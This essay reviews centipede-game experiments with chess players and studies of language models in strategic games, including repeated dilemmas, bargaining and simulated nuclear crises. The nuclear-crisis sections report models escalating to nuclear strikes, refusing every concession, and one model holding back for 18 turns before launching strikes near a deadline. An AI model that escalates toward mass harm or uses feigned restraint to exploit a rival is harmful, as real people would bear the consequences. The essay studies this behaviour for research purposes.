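In the centipede game, backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once, but hardly anyone does. Levitt, List and Sadoff report in *Checkmate* (2009) that only about 5 percent of subjects stopped at the first turn in an experiment that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1992. McKelvey and Palfrey chose the game because they expected Nash equilibrium to make its worst predictions there.

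People might pass because they can't reason backwards, like to cooperate, or expect the other player to pass. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested the game with highly ranked chess players, who should have no trouble reasoning backwards. The stakes were as follows.

| Game stops at | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
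| **First player gets** | $4 | $2 | $16 | $8 | $64 | $32 | $256 |
| **Second player gets** | $1 | $8 | $4 | $32 | $16 | $128 | $64 |

In 69 percent of these games, the first player stopped at once and took the $4. All 26 Grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) who moved first did the same.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij then brought students and chess players into a laboratory. When students played each other, only 3 percent of games ended at the first turn, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013), a blog post about the experiment. When students played chess players, about ten times as many games ended at the first turn. Chess players also stopped at the first turn less often against students than against each other. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's rationality and her estimate of her opponent's, not on altruism. The change in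 the students' behaviour is good evidence that the opponent's identity matters, but a student might have stopped because she expected a chess player to be greedy, not because she expected him to reason well.

Levitt and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments in 2008 and got nearly the opposite result. The first player stopped on the first move in only 3.9 percent of games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did.

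They also tested whether their players could reason backwards. In a game called race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Trust and generosity have no role, since one player's win is the other's loss. In 57 percent of pairs, one player brought the total to 10 and then to every later multiple of 10. Fifteen people played perfectly in both this game and a variant with numbers from 1 to 10. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed.

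So an inability to reason backwards doesn't explain why these players passed. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, because they often agree on draws late in a tournament or arrange to split the prize money. One Grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy who might use the money to hurt him, but could trust this opponent, a friend. More than a third of the players who reached the last turn passed there too, which cost them $64 with no chance of gaining anything, so they evidently cared about more than their own winnings.

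A few such people are enough to change what a player who cares only about money should do. If the first player passes, she gets $2 if the second player stops, and can take $16 at her next turn if he passes. Passing is therefore better on average than taking $4 if she thinks the chance that he will pass is more than one in seven. The same threshold applies at every turn except the last. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, about nine in ten second players passed, and first players who passed earned $44.85 on average. The threshold for the first player was also one in seven in the other experiment. If the second players there were as quick to stop as the first players, 31 percent of them would have passed, and first players would have earned more on average by passing.

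Both groups of chess players may still have responded well to the opponents they expected, though those who stopped at once may have been too pessimistic. It is unclear why the two groups expected such different opponents. Levitt and colleagues' pairs also played race to 100, but those who played the centipede game first stopped at once even less often. Palacios-Huerta and Volij told players that they faced another chess player, while Levitt and colleagues did not, although most of their players would have guessed it at a chess tournament. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why 69 percent of players stopped at once in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's study but only 4 percent did in Levitt and colleagues' study.

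### Number guessing against people and AI

Expectations matter as much in the number game. When a whole group plays, the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins, and common knowledge of rationality again leaves only 0. Affonso notes that people typically start at around 37. In a large group that did so, the best guess would be about 25, and a player who chose 0 because it is the only rationalizable number would lose.

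In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played games of this kind against language models. In one version, 0 is a good choice only if others also guess low, and those who chose it did so because they expected the models to choose it too. Six said the models could reason their way to the equilibrium. Another four expected the models to be cooperative, which is odd because the players gain nothing by all choosing 0 together. These numbers are tiny, but they show that two players can make the same choice with quite different ideas of their opponent.

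Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, including two versions of the number game and two of the centipede. The models scored fairly similarly on a measure of strategic depth that covers these games. They also scored similarly on coordination, but that measure is harder to interpret because it counts how often two players' choices match, and in one of its six games, matching pennies, one player is trying not to match. The prompts described the opponent only as another player, so the results don't show how the models would play if told they were facing people.

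### Dilemmas with and without a last round

Recent models do converge on defection in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is the dominant strategy. Kundu and colleagues found that eight of their nine models defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention how similar the players were. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which seemed to choose almost at random.

A model that cooperates has not necessarily thought about the dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also used a "harmony game", in which a player always does better by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Models that don't reason at length before answering cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some of them justified their choices by referring to the opponent's reputation and likely regret. The harmony game results suggest that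 these models often don't grasp the payoffs, even if their explanations sound strategic.

The models differ much more in repeated dilemmas. Across the ten games that Affonso classes as cooperation games, average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In most of these games, the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, so a player using backward induction would defect in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

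| Share of models' choices that were cooperative | Start | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | about 99% or more | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9, but never in round 10. This is close to the reputation-building equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described. Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating when nobody could punish it any more, and wrote about fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction. People cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds.

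GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the textbook prediction, but it is a small, cheap model and its strategy often did badly. Affonso's standard payoffs are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Against tit for tat, one of the fixed strategies in the experiment, always defecting earns 14 points over ten rounds, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until the last round earns 32. Always defecting is a best response to a rival who will do the same, but not to most of the others in the tournament.

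These percentages combine the Prisoner's Dilemma with games about sharing public goods and common resources, where selfish play can look different. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, while the 16 cheaper models also played each other. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 already appears in round 1, before either could react to its opponent.

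### Do stronger models play more alike?

In Affonso's results, models don't converge on one way of playing as they improve. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four most advanced models each cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time, and its two cheaper ones close to 40 percent. Within a single company's range, more capable models may cooperate more, but the companies' training methods shift cooperation in different directions.

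An earlier experiment gives another reason to doubt that each company's models have a fixed character. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas between language models and standard strategies, collecting almost 32,000 decisions. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after every round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did very badly against hostile players as a result. In Affonso's later tests, some of OpenAI's models were the most persistent defectors, while Google's newest cooperated more than half the time.

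The models were more alike in games resembling Chicken. On an index of how often a model took the risky option, 20 of Affonso's 25 models scored below 0.09. Affonso thinks training that penalizes extreme outputs may explain this. Two such models would rarely fight, but they would not be in equilibrium, because each would gain by insisting against a rival that almost always yields.

Affonso also had the models bargain over 100 tokens. Each model demanded a share, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent on average, so two of them would usually reach a deal but leave roughly 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When the models played each other, average demands stayed between 32 and 51 percent, and how much a model cooperated in the dilemmas didn't predict how much it demanded. If AIs keep making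 such moderate demands, the clashes DiGiovanni worries about should be uncommon, at least when an equal split is as obvious as it is here.

### Changing the description of the opponent

A model's choice can depend on how the prompt describes the other player, even when the information is the same. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, some models cooperated much less when the prompt presented the similarity score as a measure of difference, though an ideally rational agent would treat "80 percent similar" and "20 percent different" as the same fact. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An ideally rational agent would need some reason to treat an unavailable score as grounds for cooperating.

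When Kundu and colleagues instead let models read each other's answers and reasoning and judge how similar they were, the models consistently rated one another as highly similar and cooperated more reliably. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to programs that read each other. But unlike a submitted program, which determines its player's move, a written explanation doesn't bind the model that wrote it, so a rival could write a friendly one and defect.

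Similarity may also matter when no one mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in all 276 possible ways, including each with itself, and had every pair play four games. Similar models cooperated more. In three of the games, players saw each other's choice and reasoning after every round, so they could have recognized a familiar way of thinking. They could also have done well together just because they had the same habits, as two New Yorkers trying to meet might both go to Grand Central Station.

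### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models have also played games with many moves and a written story. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced an intention. They then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and did not have to do what they had announced.

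In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those the simulation's random accidents had escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

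Deadlines seemed to transform the contest. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Games won | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 held back while its rivals took territory in games without a deadline, but it could become very aggressive near the end of games that had one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats. Claude was the best forecaster of the three, but it made a similar mistake. One turn before a deadline, when Claude was close to victory, it took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 won by threatening to destroy Claude's cities. GPT-5.2's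 late aggression resembles Gemini 3 Pro's defection in round 10 of the repeated dilemmas, since a reputation for restraint is worth less when few turns remain.

However, the deadline games also had different stories. In one, defeat would mean the end of the regime. Another included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Payne accepts that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the content of the scenarios, but he thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough to show that deadlines mattered.

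The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn took territory from the other, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. The most serious nuclear threats counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Unlike Fearon's rivals, the models could not both gain from a compromise, because one side's gain was the other's loss. Their refusal to make concessions is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a peaceful deal offered both sides more than fighting.

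The games between copies of the same model are relevant to the idea that agents who reason alike will cooperate. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each pair played only one game, and one copy in each pair had the role of aggressor. But the results fit the theory that similarity helps only if the players treat it as a reason to expect matching choices and have something to gain from them.

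*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had less alarming results. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

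Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from the number of decisions. Jensen and colleagues' models gave one answer to one question and never faced the other side's response, while Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. That is still well short of 95 percent, and the rest of the difference may come from the rules, the stories, the models or the presence of a rival that fights back.

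The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on how dramatically the question was worded. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the variation between countries may be sensible, since their real nuclear policies differ, but policy differences don't justify much of the variation between runs of the same question. The models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A rival would find these models hard to predict, but nothing suggests that they choose each option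 with the probability an equilibrium would require.

### Familiar games and pretend stakes

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears many times in language models' training data, so they may recall an answer instead of working it out. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, but a model could still recognize the game from its standard payoffs. Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs and found that most language models changed their choices roughly as a simple mathematical model predicted, and matched its predictions more closely when they reasoned for longer, which suggests that they weren't just reciting. Imitation is harder to rule out in a nuclear crisis, because the training data also includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, but they could have learned to imitate different kinds of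 leader.

Chess players have a related problem with unfamiliar games. When Levitt and colleagues let players add any number from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 9, the winning totals changed from 10, 20 and 30 to 1, 12 and 23. The share of pairs that solved the game at the first opportunity fell from 57 percent to 13 percent. An AI that plays a famous game perfectly might fail to recognize the same structure in a real dispute.

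The chess players could win up to $256, while a model plays for points it isn't known to want. The model may care more about seeming helpful, staying in character or avoiding violent language. GPT-5.2's restraint looks like bad strategy if its goal was to win territory, but it could have been reasonable for a leader who mainly wanted to avoid nuclear war. Payne considers this possibility and suspects that training taught the model to avoid escalation. We can't tell from a choice alone whether a model reasoned badly about the payoffs in the prompt or was competently pursuing other goals.

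This makes the experiments weak evidence about ideally rational AIs, whose choices would follow exactly from their goals and beliefs. The experiments are better evidence about the systems companies have been building, but that evidence becomes outdated quickly. By late 2026, developers had released more capable successors to the models in these studies, and Affonso's results give no reason to assume that a successor will play like the model it replaces.
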